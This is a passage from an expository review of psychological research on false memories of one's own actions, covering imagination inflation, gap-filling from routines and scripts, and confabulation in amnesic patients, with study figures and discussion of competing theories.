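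After longer delays, forgetting a performed action can become more common than falsely claiming an imagined one. Two weeks after the second session, the younger adults in Thomas and Bulevich's experiment falsely claimed 4% of the actions that they had imagined only in the first session, but failed to claim 32% of the performed actions that they had not imagined since. Counting only false claims would have missed most of their errors.

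### Keeping track of what is already done

Psychologists use the term output monitoring for keeping track of which planned actions one has already done. When it fails, people can forget that they have taken a pill and take it twice, or wrongly believe that they have taken it and miss a dose. The second error resembles an agent's false claim that it has done something.

Koriat and colleagues studied output monitoring by asking people which words they had already said. In their first experiment, 20 adults in their twenties and 20 aged 65 to 87 learned a list of 28 words and recalled it aloud, five times over. Within a single recall, older adults repeated words at a rate of 23%, compared with 13% for younger adults. Some of them asked whether they had said a word before, and the experimenter gave a neutral reply.

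Someone might repeat a word on purpose to help herself think of others, so repetition does not prove that she had forgotten saying it. In a second experiment, 30 younger and 30 older adults therefore recalled a list of 24 words and then sorted all the words into those they had recalled and those they had not. Older adults classed 35% of the words they had recalled as not recalled, compared with 8% for younger adults. The opposite error was rare in both groups, with older adults claiming to have recalled 7% of the words they had not, and younger adults 5%. Older adults who were worse at recognising what they had recalled also tended to repeat themselves more.

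The third experiment separated memory for what people had studied from memory for what they had done. 80 people studied 24 words, then sorted cards on which those words and 24 new ones each appeared twice. For every card, they decided whether the word came from the study list and whether they had already sorted it. Older adults treated a second appearance as a first one for 41% of the studied words and 55% of the new words, while younger adults did so for 12% and 17%. The older adults' memory disadvantage was larger for which words they had already sorted than for which words they had studied.

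In all three experiments, people's main problem was losing track of things they had done. But they had spoken or sorted the words minutes before, and they had no strong reason to expect that they had dealt with any particular word, whereas someone who takes a pill every morning has a strong reason to expect that they have taken today's.

Koriat and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilkins and Baddeley that was closer to taking pills. In it, 31 people carried a small clock and had to operate it at set times. They missed 30 occasions in all and never operated the clock twice when they should have done so once. Koriat and colleagues infer that people who missed an occasion did not notice, and that people who operated the clock remembered doing so. But the clock would show the same gap whether a person forgot the task altogether or thought of it, later remembered the thought, and concluded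 that the job was done.

In 1998, Gilles Einstein, Mark McDaniel and colleagues studied habitual tasks in the laboratory by asking people to press a key exactly once during each of a series of tasks. Older adults were especially likely to press it again when they also had to attend to something else. A missed press is as ambiguous as a missed occasion with the clock. After several rounds, participants have many memories of pressing the key and of meaning to press it, and they could mistake any of these for a memory of pressing it in the current round.

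People keep better track of what they have done when they can perceive themselves doing it. Koriat and colleagues mention experiments in which people recalled words aloud while white noise through headphones made it harder to hear their own voices. The noise made them worse at remembering which words they had said, and they repeated more of them. Physical movement also helps. Koriat, Pearlman-Avnion and Ben-Zur (1998), in *The subjective organization of input and output events in memory*, had 80 people learn 20 action phrases over ten rounds, either saying the phrases or acting them out. Acting them out, during either learning or the test, generally helped people recall more phrases, recall them more accurately and keep better track of which ones they had already produced.

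This advantage of performing over reading is called the enactment effect. In *The Enactment Effect*, Roberts, MacLeod and Fernandes reviewed 145 behavioural studies of it, 7 brain-imaging studies and 31 studies of neurological patients. In the brain-scanning study mentioned earlier, Brandt and colleagues found more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, when people remembered performed actions than when they remembered imagined ones.

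### Questions and cues that reduce errors

The wording of a question can change how often people claim to have done something. Before the experiment described above, Neszmélyi and Pfister ran a version in which 49 other people answered yes or no to "Did you perform the action?" They said yes to 62% of the actions they had commanded SAM to perform and 47% of those they had only read about. In the later experiment, where people could choose among four sources, the figures were 26% and 21%.

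On a yes-or-no test, people who recognise an action but can't recall its source may say yes because they recognise it. When a test offers several sources, they can spread their guesses among them. The choice may also prompt them to look for evidence of each source, but correct claims fell too, so a change in guessing alone could explain much of the drop. The two experiments also used different participants, so the comparison is informal.

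Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson had reported a similar effect in 1989. They showed people a picture and then gave them a misleading description of it. In a yes-or-no test, people often said they had seen details that only the description had mentioned. They made this mistake much less often when they had to say whether each detail came from the picture, the description or both.

Thomas and Bulevich's second experiment had 216 older and 108 younger participants. Just before the test, half of them received advice on how to judge whether they had performed or imagined an action. The advice was that memories of performing an action might include how an object looked or felt in the hand, while memories of imagining it might include closing their eyes or hearing the experimenter read the instruction.

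The advice considerably reduced older adults' false claims to have performed actions they had only imagined. For actions imagined in the first session and five more times in the second, the rate of false claims after two days was 30% without the advice and 12% with it. After two weeks, the rates were 50% and 37%. The advice hardly changed correct claims about performed actions. For performed actions that were later imagined five times, the rate of correct claims after two days was 99% with or without the advice, and after two weeks it was 92% without the advice and 89% with it. The advice thus made older adults more accurate, whereas a general reluctance to say "I did it" would have reduced correct claims as well.

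The advice did not help younger adults, who were tested only after two weeks. They falsely claimed 24% of these actions with or without it. Thomas and Bulevich conclude that older adults store the details that distinguish doing something from imagining it, but often fail to use them unless someone suggests it. Younger adults may already have been using whatever details they still remembered.

People can also reason from what they fail to remember. Someone who asks herself whether she has ever kissed a plastic frog may find no memory of it and conclude that she hasn't, because she would remember it. Psychologists call this the distinctiveness heuristic. Chad Dodson and Daniel Schacter demonstrated it in 2001 in an article whose title begins "If I had said it I would have remembered it". They had people study lists of related words. Those who said the words aloud were less likely than those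 who only heard them to later misremember studying a related word that was not on the list. The speakers expected to remember saying a word, so they took having no such memory as a sign that the word was new.

This reasoning fails in two situations that matter here. First, repeatedly imagining an odd action creates the vivid memory that people would otherwise notice was missing. This may be why people in Loftus's experiment made false claims about bizarre actions as well as familiar ones. Second, the reasoning doesn't work for routine actions, because people don't expect to remember them. The woman on her way to the station can't tell herself that she would remember locking the door, since on most mornings she locks it and doesn't remember doing so.

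### Disputes about imagination inflation

Imagining things can sometimes improve memory. Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021), in *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, gave 120 people sentences such as "the karate champion hit the cinder block", which people often misremember as saying that the champion broke the block. Participants imagined the sentences, memorised them or paid attention to them, and later filled in missing words. Those who had imagined the sentences recalled more of the original wording and gave the false version 36% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had memorised them and 46% for those who had paid attention.

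However, the people who imagined the sentences had a five-second pause after each one, while the others solved arithmetic problems. Maraver and colleagues ran a second experiment with 113 people to separate the effect of imagining from that of the pause. Those who imagined the sentences again made fewer errors (41% against 47%), but the evidence was much weaker. The difference was significant on a conventional test, but a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, was inconclusive.

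These results conflict less with imagination inflation than they seem to. Maraver and colleagues suggest that imagining something may make it easier to remember later, whether or not it is true. Their participants imagined sentences they had read, so what they remembered was mostly correct, whereas people in imagination inflation studies imagine doing things they have not done. If imagining has this effect, correct and false claims should both rise, as they do in Thomas and Bulevich's table.

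A different dispute concerns imagination inflation for events in people's own lives. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) describes the procedure that Maryanne Garry and colleagues introduced in 1996. People rate how likely it is that each of 40 events happened to them in childhood, on a scale from 1 to 8. Two weeks later, they imagine four of eight events they had rated low. The experimenter then pretends to have lost the first answers and asks them to fill in the list again. They rate the imagined events as more likely than they did the first time.

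Part of this rise may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high measurements to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose a man's answer about whether he once got stuck in a tree varies from day to day between 2 and 4. An experimenter who picks events with low ratings is more likely to choose this one if he answered 2, and his next answer will then probably be higher, whether or not he imagines the event in between. In 2001 Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued that this could explain imagination inflation. The objection has some force because experimenters usually choose events that people have rated as unlikely, according to the review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*.

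The regression explanation does not apply equally to every measure. Ratings of events that people do not imagine should also drift upwards if the experimenter chooses those events by the same rule. A rise in the ratings of imagined events therefore proves little on its own, but regression alone cannot explain a larger rise for imagined events than for comparable control events.

Dudek and Polczyk made this comparison in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the data are collected. Each of 279 people imagined three childhood events chosen at random from a set of six, and the other three served as controls. Imagining an event raised people's confidence that it had happened, compared with the control events. Because the imagined events were chosen at random, regression toward the mean should have affected both sets equally.

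They mainly wanted to know whether people who distrust their own memories are more susceptible to imagination inflation. They tried to induce distrust in about half the participants, partly by telling them falsely that they had done badly on a memory test. Neither this attempt nor people's usual level of distrust had the expected effect. Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, gave a large group of people an imagination inflation exercise and two other standard false memory tests, one using misleading information and one using lists of related words. People who were susceptible in one were not generally susceptible in the others.

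Even with controls, studies of childhood events don't show whether a higher rating is a mistake. Imagining getting stuck in a tree may remind someone of a time she really did, and the experimenter usually can't check. Thomas and Bulevich give this as their reason for studying actions in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows exactly what each person did.

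## Experiments on memories filled in from general knowledge

In most of the experiments on imagined and watched actions, people had already imagined or watched an action before they wrongly claimed to have done it. But general knowledge can also supply a step that a person neither imagined nor watched. The woman on her way to the station, for example, usually locks her door, and only for that reason believes she locked it this time.

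### Bartlett and "The War of the Ghosts"

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, reported the best-known early experiments on such errors in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering*, he described a method in which a person studied a story, a passage of argument or a simple drawing, then tried to reproduce it several times over a long period.

His most famous material was a Native American folktale called "The War of the Ghosts". DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reprints a version that one participant wrote after 20 hours. In it, a young man declines to join a war party "on the ground of family ties", whereas in the original he says that he might be killed and that his relatives do not know where he has gone. The participant also changed the canoe to a boat, but kept one of the strangest details, that something black comes out of a man's mouth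 shortly before he dies.

Bartlett concluded that remembering is an "imaginative reconstruction" and "hardly ever really exact". Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that his experiments could not support such a general claim. He chose folktales partly because he expected them to change in the retelling, though he found changes in more familiar material too. His participants also wrote alone, without the listeners who shape a story in ordinary life. He knew of impressive feats of memory as well, including that of a woman who recalled two names from one of the folktales about ten years later. His readers could not tell how common the errors were because he printed sample reproductions but no overall figures, as Roediger and McDermott (1995) point out in *Creating False Memories*.

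For decades, psychologists who tried to repeat the experiment failed to find the growing errors. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced much of the disagreement to the time between tests. People recall more on each test when the tests are close together, even with "The War of the Ghosts", but they forget when the gaps are long.

Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed Bartlett's procedure closely. They had people write out the story 15 minutes after reading it, again a week later, and, for as many as they could reach, again after six months. People forgot much of the story, and distortions made up a growing proportion of what they wrote. At the longer delays they also added statements of their own. These results confirm Bartlett's pattern but don't isolate the effect of delay, because the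 same people retold the story each time and some of the later errors may have been accurate memories of their own earlier mistakes.

### Steps that a story never mentioned

Bartlett's folktale was hard to remember because it did not fit what his readers knew. Routine events, by contrast, fit so well that people have trouble separating what they read from what they already knew.

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, first checked that people share such knowledge. They asked 161 students to list about 20 actions in one of five routines, such as visiting a doctor or eating in a restaurant. The restaurant lists contained 730 actions in all, and only four were each listed by only one student.

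Another 18 students read 18 short stories about routines, did something else for 20 minutes, and then wrote down what they remembered. Each story included only some of the steps in its routine. In one, John checks in with a doctor's receptionist and looks through some magazines, but the story doesn't describe him entering the office. Of the actions that students recalled, 19% belonged to the routine but had not appeared in the story. When students had also read a second story of the same type, such as Bill's visit to the dentist, the figure rose to 31%.

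In the next experiment, 45 students rated sentences from 1 ("very sure I did not read this") to 7 ("very sure I did read it"). The false sentences in the last column mostly combined people, places and actions from the stories in the wrong way.

| Stories read about the same type of routine | Steps the story stated | Typical steps it left out | False sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
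| Two | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| Three | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

After one story, the average rating for the missing steps was just below the midpoint of the scale, which does not show that students generally believed they had read them. After two or three related stories, the average was well above the midpoint. Some students may have confused John's visit with Bill's, but related stories also raised the ratings of steps that none of the stories had mentioned, from 3.49 to 4.75. Bower and colleagues treat this last result with caution because they had not balanced the materials for that comparison.

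They considered two explanations. In the first, a reader of John's story immediately fills in the whole routine and stores it, marking each step that the text stated. As the marks fade, she can no longer tell the stated steps from the ones she filled in. In the second, the reader stores only the stated steps, but reading about them also activates the matching steps in her general knowledge of such visits and, more weakly, the rest of the routine. When she later sees a test sentence, she first looks for it in her memory of the story. If she doesn't find it, she checks how active the corresponding step is in her general knowledge. A highly active step seems like one that she read and then forgot, so she accepts the sentence.

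Bower and colleagues preferred the second explanation because it accounts for the effect of related stories. Reading about Bill's trip to the dentist should affect memory for John's trip to the doctor if both stories activate the same general knowledge, but not if readers store a separate, complete copy of each visit. Under the second explanation, the mistake is also a source error like those described earlier, since the reader notices that a step seems familiar but misjudges why.

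In *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979) tested the hypothesis that a memory of a restaurant meal consists of a pointer to the general restaurant routine plus a separate tag for each atypical action. Someone who watched a diner read the menu, eat, pay and pick a pen up off the floor would store the pointer and a tag for picking up the pen. Later she could say with some confidence whether the diner picked up a pen, but she would say that he read the menu whether or not he had.

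Experiments by Graesser's group in 1979 and 1980 supported this contrast. According to *Memory for scripts in young and older adults*, people remembered unusual actions better than typical ones, and they often recalled or recognised very typical actions that the text had never stated.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people remember surprising things better than expected ones. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* (Yacoby et al., 2026) describes some experiments in which people better remembered material that fitted their expectations, and many others in which they better remembered material that stood out, such as the word "potato" in a list of fruits. These differences may come partly from how experimenters score memory. As with planned and performed actions, a habit of saying yes produces errors only if the test includes typical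 actions that did not occur.

### Steps cut from a film

Readers expect a story to leave things out, so they hardly notice a missing step in a text. They can more easily see that a step is missing when they watch a film of someone carrying out a task.

*Person and Event Characteristics Affect False Recognitions* (Gerrie, 2007) describes an experiment that Gerrie, Belcher and Garry published in 2006. People watched a film of a woman making a sandwich. The experimenters had cut the most crucial parts for some viewers and the least crucial parts for others. In a later memory test, people claimed to have seen parts that were missing from their version, more often when those parts were less crucial.

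The importance of a step can affect false memories in two ways. Crucial steps come to mind easily, so viewers might be expected to fill them in most readily. The actions that Bower and colleagues' students listed most often also tended to be the ones that people rated most important. But the absence of a crucial step also leaves an obvious hole in the film, which makes a false memory less likely. This second effect seems to have been stronger in the sandwich film, which may explain the apparent inconsistency with the story experiments.

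Gerrie tested this by showing the clips out of order to make gaps harder to spot. People then noticed fewer of the missing crucial parts and more often claimed to have seen them. Scrambling the clips did not change how many missing non-crucial parts they noticed. Viewers with greater working memory capacity, roughly the ability to keep several things in mind at once, were less likely to make false claims about crucial parts, but no less likely to make them about non-crucial parts. Both results suggest that people avoid false memories of crucial parts by following the event closely enough to notice that something is missing.

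Gerrie and Garry (2011) reported in *Warnings Reduce False Memories for Missing Aspects of Events* that warnings can help. In Gerrie's thesis, a warning before the film reduced errors more than a warning after it, mainly because it worked better for the non-crucial parts. For crucial parts, the two worked about equally well. A warning after the film cannot change what viewers noticed while watching, so it can help only if they still have some evidence to check. The result may mean that viewers usually retain such evidence about important steps, but little about minor ones unless they have been looking out for gaps.

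People also find it hard to notice smaller omissions. In *Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts* (Maki, 1989), people read descriptions of routine actions and later said whether each description had changed. They detected added details better than deleted ones. Added details were easier to detect if they were unexpected, but whether a deleted detail was expected made no difference.

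### False memories that people are sure of

A reader who accepts a sentence because it seems plausible may know she is guessing. But people can also be confident about things they have filled in. The clearest evidence of this comes from experiments with word lists.

Roediger and McDermott developed a procedure that James Deese had published in 1959. They read aloud lists of words that were all associated with a word not on the list. For example, "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream" are all associated with "sleep". In their first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down what they remembered right after each list. Although the students were told not to guess, they wrote the missing word for 40% of the lists. All other wrong words combined appeared for only 14% of the lists.

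On a recognition test a few minutes later, students accepted 84% of the missing words and 86% of the words they had heard. They were "sure" about 58% of the missing words and 75% of the real ones. In a second experiment, 30 other students said whether they remembered hearing each word they recognised or merely knew it had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, they said they remembered hearing 72% of the missing words they accepted, the same proportion as for real words.

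The word lists show that a feeling of remembering does not guarantee that a memory is accurate, even minutes after the event. They do not prove that people are equally confident about filled-in steps of a routine. A list of words associated with "sleep" is not a routine, although Roediger and McDermott suggest that it may work somewhat like a schema. Students may also have thought of the missing word as they listened, in which case they mistook a thought for a sound.

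Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that people recall fewer of the real words as time passes, while their recall of the missing word tends to stay high or even rise, so a growing share of what they recall is false.

### Guessing the source from what usually happens

General knowledge also affects people's judgments about where a genuine memory came from. In a typical experiment, a doctor and a lawyer each make a series of statements, and participants later say who made which. Someone who remembers a remark about medicine but not the speaker tends to attribute it to the doctor. Such expectations mainly affect people's guesses when they cannot recall a source.

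People do not always guess from stereotypes, however. Bayen and Kuhlmann (2011), in *Influences of source–item contingency and schematic knowledge on source monitoring*, tested the idea that people prefer to rely on frequencies they have observed and fall back on stereotypes only when they have not noticed the real pattern. If a participant noticed that the doctor and the lawyer made equally many medical remarks, she should guess each about equally often when she forgot who had made one.

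Bayen and Kuhlmann's two experiments supported this. In the first, participants whose attention was divided while they took in the statements guessed according to the stereotype. In the second, the experimenters varied how often each source made each type of statement, and participants guessed according to the real pattern when it contradicted the stereotype. *Schema bias in source monitoring varies with encoding conditions (2012)* gives the same account and adds that people can also be biased towards the stereotype when they believe the frequencies they observed agree with it.

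In the example of the locked door, the woman's guess should therefore depend on her recent record as well as her habits. If she has noticed that she forgot to lock up several times this month, she should be less inclined to assume that she locked the door today. But a distracted person is less likely to notice such lapses.

People may also misjudge how much they are guessing. According to *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, expectations affect people's memory for sources and their beliefs about that memory in opposite directions. People can feel most certain of a source because they would expect it, although in some experiments they remember unexpected sources better.

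### Why a poor memory can produce a normal account

Suppose the woman's morning routine has ten steps, and today she left out the last one, locking the door. If she remembers the whole morning, she will describe nine steps, but if she remembers only three and fills in the rest from habit, she will describe all ten. The less she remembers, the more her account will resemble an ordinary morning, and the ten-step account will seem more complete to a listener. It will probably also be in the right order, since Bower and colleagues found that people who read the steps of a routine in scrambled order tended to recall them in the usual order.

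People do remember some departures from routine. In another of Bower and colleagues' experiments, 24 students recalled 53% of the interruptions in stories about routines, compared with 38% of the routine actions. They best recalled obstacles, such as a menu in a language the diner can't read (60%), and distractions, such as a waiter spilling soup on someone (56%). They recalled 42% of minor errors, such as a waitress bringing a hot dog instead of a hamburger, which was not reliably more than for routine actions. People probably find it even harder to remember that they forgot a step, because the omission usually interrupts nothing. If the woman simply walked away from the door, there was no memorable event, such as her key snapping in the lock.

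Filling in gaps is nevertheless a sensible way to use a limited memory. If the woman forgets to lock her door only one morning in a hundred, she will be right 99% of the time by assuming she locked it. Bartlett thought memory should be flexible for a similar reason. According to Ost and Costall, he held that surroundings partly change and partly persist, so people need to adapt what they have learned rather than repeat it exactly. He also used schemas to explain accurate memory, since someone with detailed knowledge of a subject can fit each new fact into what they already know.

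People could hardly understand one another without filling gaps. Bower and colleagues give the example of a story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, pays and leaves. The story doesn't say that he ate, but readers assume he did, which lets them make sense of a later sentence about tomato stains on his shirt. A reader who claims that the story mentioned him eating is wrong, though John probably did eat. Similarly, viewers who claimed to have seen a missing part of the sandwich film hadn't seen it, but the woman in the film had presumably done it, since the experimenters had to cut it out.

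Both kinds of experiment therefore count as errors many beliefs that would be correct answers to the question "What happened?" But if the woman on her way to the station has no memory of locking the door because she never locked it, filling in that step gives her a false belief about the door itself.

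## Confabulating patients and everyday lapses

The woman on her way to the station fills in one missing step and is right about the rest of her morning, but some people with brain damage fill in whole days. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes hospital patients who, when asked what they did yesterday, say they went to work or had dinner at home "as usual".

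Most people with memory loss don't confabulate. Doctors first described confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition. They have since seen it in people with encephalitis, head injuries, Alzheimer's disease or a ruptured aneurysm (a weak, bulging section of an artery) at the front of the brain. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 brain areas where damage can lead to confabulation.

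### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1987 the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman divided confabulation into two kinds. Provoked confabulation is a false response to a question or a memory test, and he regarded it as a normal reaction to a poor memory. Spontaneous confabulation occurs without prompting, and he attributed it to frontal lobe damage combined with amnesia.

This division leaves out whether patients act on what they say. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an aneurysm, who kept walking out of therapy sessions because she believed she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. A young lawyer with encephalitis searched desperately for her files, convinced she was due in court. Schnider calls this behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. He distinguishes it from false answers patients give only in conversation,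 from wrong words people add when they recall a list, and from rare, fantastic stories.

Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, looked for all four forms in 29 patients with severe amnesia. Ten acted on their false beliefs. Five of them tried to leave the unit to go to work, and another thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. One patient who was not among the ten said he was a spy and that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter.

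The patients who acted on their beliefs did not always confabulate more in conversation. Seven of them completed a questionnaire about their own lives and general knowledge, and each gave between 1 and 16 confabulated answers. Eleven patients who neither acted on false beliefs nor told fantastic stories also completed it. All of them confabulated at least once, but none more than seven times.

### Three explanations

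Marcia Johnson and her colleagues explain confabulation as failed source monitoring. On this view, a patient remembers something he imagined, heard about or did years ago, and takes it for a memory of yesterday.

People with Alzheimer's disease do make such mistakes. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (El Haj, Colombel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which patients put some objects in a bag and imagined putting in others. Later, they tended to claim that they had put in the objects they had only imagined putting in. In another experiment, patients showed imagination inflation, as healthy people do. The paper also mentions carers' daily worry that a patient will skip a dose of medicine because she falsely remembers taking it.

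But poor source monitoring alone can't make someone confabulate. In 1997 Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor compared a patient who confabulated with patients who had frontal lobe damage but didn't confabulate. He was no worse than they were at remembering sources, so the researchers concluded that something else must contribute.

Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch attribute confabulation to a failure in how people search for memories and check them. Someone trying to recall last weekend normally looks for cues, considers what comes to mind and rejects what can't be right. If damage to the lower frontal lobes disrupts this process, the patient accepts the first idea that occurs to him. This explanation covers errors about what happened as well as about where a memory came from. It also predicts that patients will make mistakes about general knowledge when a question requires a similar amount of searching.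 Gilboa and colleagues found this in 2006, when confabulating patients retelling fairy tales and Bible stories added more false details than other people did.

Schnider proposes an earlier and simpler check, in which the orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes) signals when a memory has nothing to do with the present. Without that signal, the psychiatrist's memory of having patients to see feels like a current duty. He adds that the brain stores thoughts that get past this check as real, so confabulating patients may later recall events they have only talked about as if they had experienced them.

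He tests the filter with a long series of pictures, some of them repeated. In the first run, people say whether they have already seen each picture, and they can answer correctly by judging whether it looks familiar. They then go through the same pictures again and must say "yes" only to those that have already appeared in the current run. Every picture now looks familiar, so they have to separate the pictures they have seen in this run from those they saw only in the first.

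Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* describes a 1999 study in which Schnider and Radek Ptak compared six amnesic patients who acted on their confabulations with 12 similarly amnesic patients who did not. According to Schnider, patients in such studies who act on false beliefs increasingly claim to have already seen pictures that are appearing for the first time in the current run, while other amnesic patients do not. Patients who regain the ability to do the task also stop confabulating and work out where they are. This supports a connection between failing the task and confabulating, although healing in one part of the brain could restore two separate abilities at once.

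The picture task resembles a test of source memory, since people have to decide which run a memory came from. Schnider argues that ordinary source tests require deliberate effort, whereas healthy people do his task intuitively. Recordings of their brain activity showed that the distinctive response to these pictures began 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared, before they had recognised it. But Johnson's framework also allows for quick, automatic judgments, so the two kinds of task differ less than Schnider's argument suggests. The evidence against her explanation comes mostly from tests of slower judgments.

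Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could check a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" within a third of a second. Schnider claims only that the brain can tell this quickly whether a memory concerns the present, without establishing exactly what it is a memory of. Dalla Barba and La Corte also object that the picture task covers a short period, while patients confabulate about events from much further back.

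Nahum and colleagues' results suggest that the explanations may apply to different patients. Those who acted on their false beliefs tended to fail both the picture task and a second test of the filter, in which they had to abandon a prediction that no longer held. False answers to questions were associated with failure on only one of the two tests, and with poor mental flexibility and a tendency to fill gaps. The wrong words patients added to lists were not associated with any particular deficit.

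An older theory holds that patients make things up to hide the embarrassment of not remembering. To test for a habit of filling gaps, Nahum and colleagues asked patients about both real and invented people, places and words, with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Of the 25 patients with a recorded score, 20 made nothing up. Embarrassment may explain some false answers in conversation, but most of these patients could evidently admit when they didn't know something, while still giving false accounts of their own lives.

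### Routines reported as yesterday's events

None of these theories predicts much about what patients will claim to have done. Gianfranco Dalla Barba, Valentina La Corte and their colleagues have studied this with a set of 165 questions, the Confabulation Battery. Some questions are about public facts, and others are about what the patient did recently or will do tomorrow. For a few, such as "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?", the normal answer is "I don't know". The researchers check answers about personal events with the patient's relatives.

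La Corte, Serra and colleagues (2010), in *Confabulation in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia*, questioned ten people with mild Alzheimer's disease and eight amnesic patients who confabulated for other reasons. The 18 patients produced 424 confabulations. Patients mistook habits, repeated events or well-learned information for particular events in 42% of the confabulations in the Alzheimer's group and 62% in the amnesic group.

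Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016), in *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, tested 13 other severe confabulators twice, about a year apart. All had brain damage from strokes, head injuries, loss of oxygen or other causes, dating from at least two months before the first test. They produced 471 confabulations the first time and 396 the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three raters sorted the confabulations by content.

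| Type of confabulation | First test | About a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Habits taken for particular events | 37% | 36% |
| True events put in the wrong time or place | 19% | 19% |
| Plausible events with no recognisable source | 18% | 20% |
| Confusions with related events or between relatives | 18% | 20% |

Extremely bizarre answers were rare, as they were in La Corte and colleagues' study, where they made up less than 5%.

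These percentages are shares of the false answers, so they don't measure how often patients confabulate. On the first test, the 13 patients confabulated on an average of 36 of the 165 questions. The habits category also includes future plans and, for questions about public facts, well-known events that patients gave in place of the right answer. For example, one patient, in a wheelchair in hospital, said he was going to work tomorrow. The share of false answers that reported a routine as something that happened yesterday must therefore be smaller than 37%. All these figures come from overlapping teams with a theory about habits, although the raters worked independently.

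The patients' confabulations followed a pattern. When patients had confabulated on a question the first time, they did so again 45% of the time. If the second set of confabulations had been spread evenly over all the questions, the figure would have been about 18%. Some kinds of question drew far more confabulations than others, which explains part of the difference. When patients confabulated on the same question twice, their answers were of the same type 73% of the time.

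In Dalla Barba's explanation, a routine repeated hundreds of times, such as going to work, leaves a more stable trace in the brain than a single event, such as a particular lunch on a hospital ward. When a patient tries to remember yesterday and can't reach any trace of it, he retrieves the trace of his routine instead and experiences it as a memory of yesterday.

Serra, La Corte and colleagues (2014), in *Confabulators mistake multiplicity for uniqueness*, tested the idea that confabulators treat repeated events as single ones by showing patients some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients judged that they had seen the repeated items only once, while amnesic patients who didn't confabulate did not make this mistake. The result fits the idea, but it doesn't show that this confusion causes patients to report their routines when asked about yesterday, because judging how often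 one has seen an item is a very different task from describing a day.

Poor control over thinking could also lead patients to report a routine instead of a particular event. Burgess and McNeil proposed this explanation in 1999 for a patient who did so. Gilboa and Moscovitch hold that patients accept the first idea that comes to mind. If so, they are likely to report routines, which come to mind easily. Dalla Barba and colleagues consider poor control an unlikely explanation for their own 13 patients. Four of the patients did badly on a test of frontal lobe function, but none of the four confabulated more than the others.

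Dalla Barba and La Corte also argue that confabulation requires an at least partly working hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for remembering events. Schnider disputes this, citing patients with very extensive hippocampal damage. The two sides are partly describing different kinds of patients. Only one of the 13 patients had a lesion in the orbitofrontal cortex, but Dalla Barba and colleagues chose them because they gave false answers, while Schnider's theory concerns patients who act on their false beliefs.

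A hospital stay makes this kind of error easy to see because it interrupts the patient's routine. If the same patient still had a job and lived at home, "I went to work yesterday" would usually be true. The errors that Dalla Barba and colleagues record therefore depend on how much the patient's life has changed as well as on how he remembers it.

Recognising the errors also takes some knowledge of the patient's life. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a patient, MG, who told the radiologist before a brain scan that he had come to hospital with a friend who was being admitted to neurology. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for the scan. The friend did not exist, but the story explained why MG was there, and the radiologist suspected nothing.

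### Invented reasons

Other patients may also confabulate again when challenged, as Henry did when he said that his children were adopted. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes a 77-year-old woman who talked about trips she had never taken and, when doctors questioned her, gave plausible reasons for having no photographs of the trips.

Healthy people also give false explanations of what they have done. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

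In a 2005 study, *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. This failure to notice is known as choice blindness. Many people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One mentioned liking earrings, although the woman that person had chosen wasn't wearing any. The reasons people gave after a swap were much like those they gave for their real choices, and about as confident.

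Both experiments concern why people did something, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people know that they did it. The shoppers had in fact chosen a pair of stockings. Johansson and colleagues' participants were wrong about which photograph they had picked, but the experimenter had just handed them false evidence. The woman wondering about her door has no such evidence. Still, the experiments show that a fluent and specific explanation is poor evidence that the person giving it remembers what happened.

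### Slips in familiar routines

In a study published in 1979, the British psychologist James Reason asked 35 volunteers to keep a diary for two weeks, noting every time they did something they hadn't intended. They recorded 433 slips.

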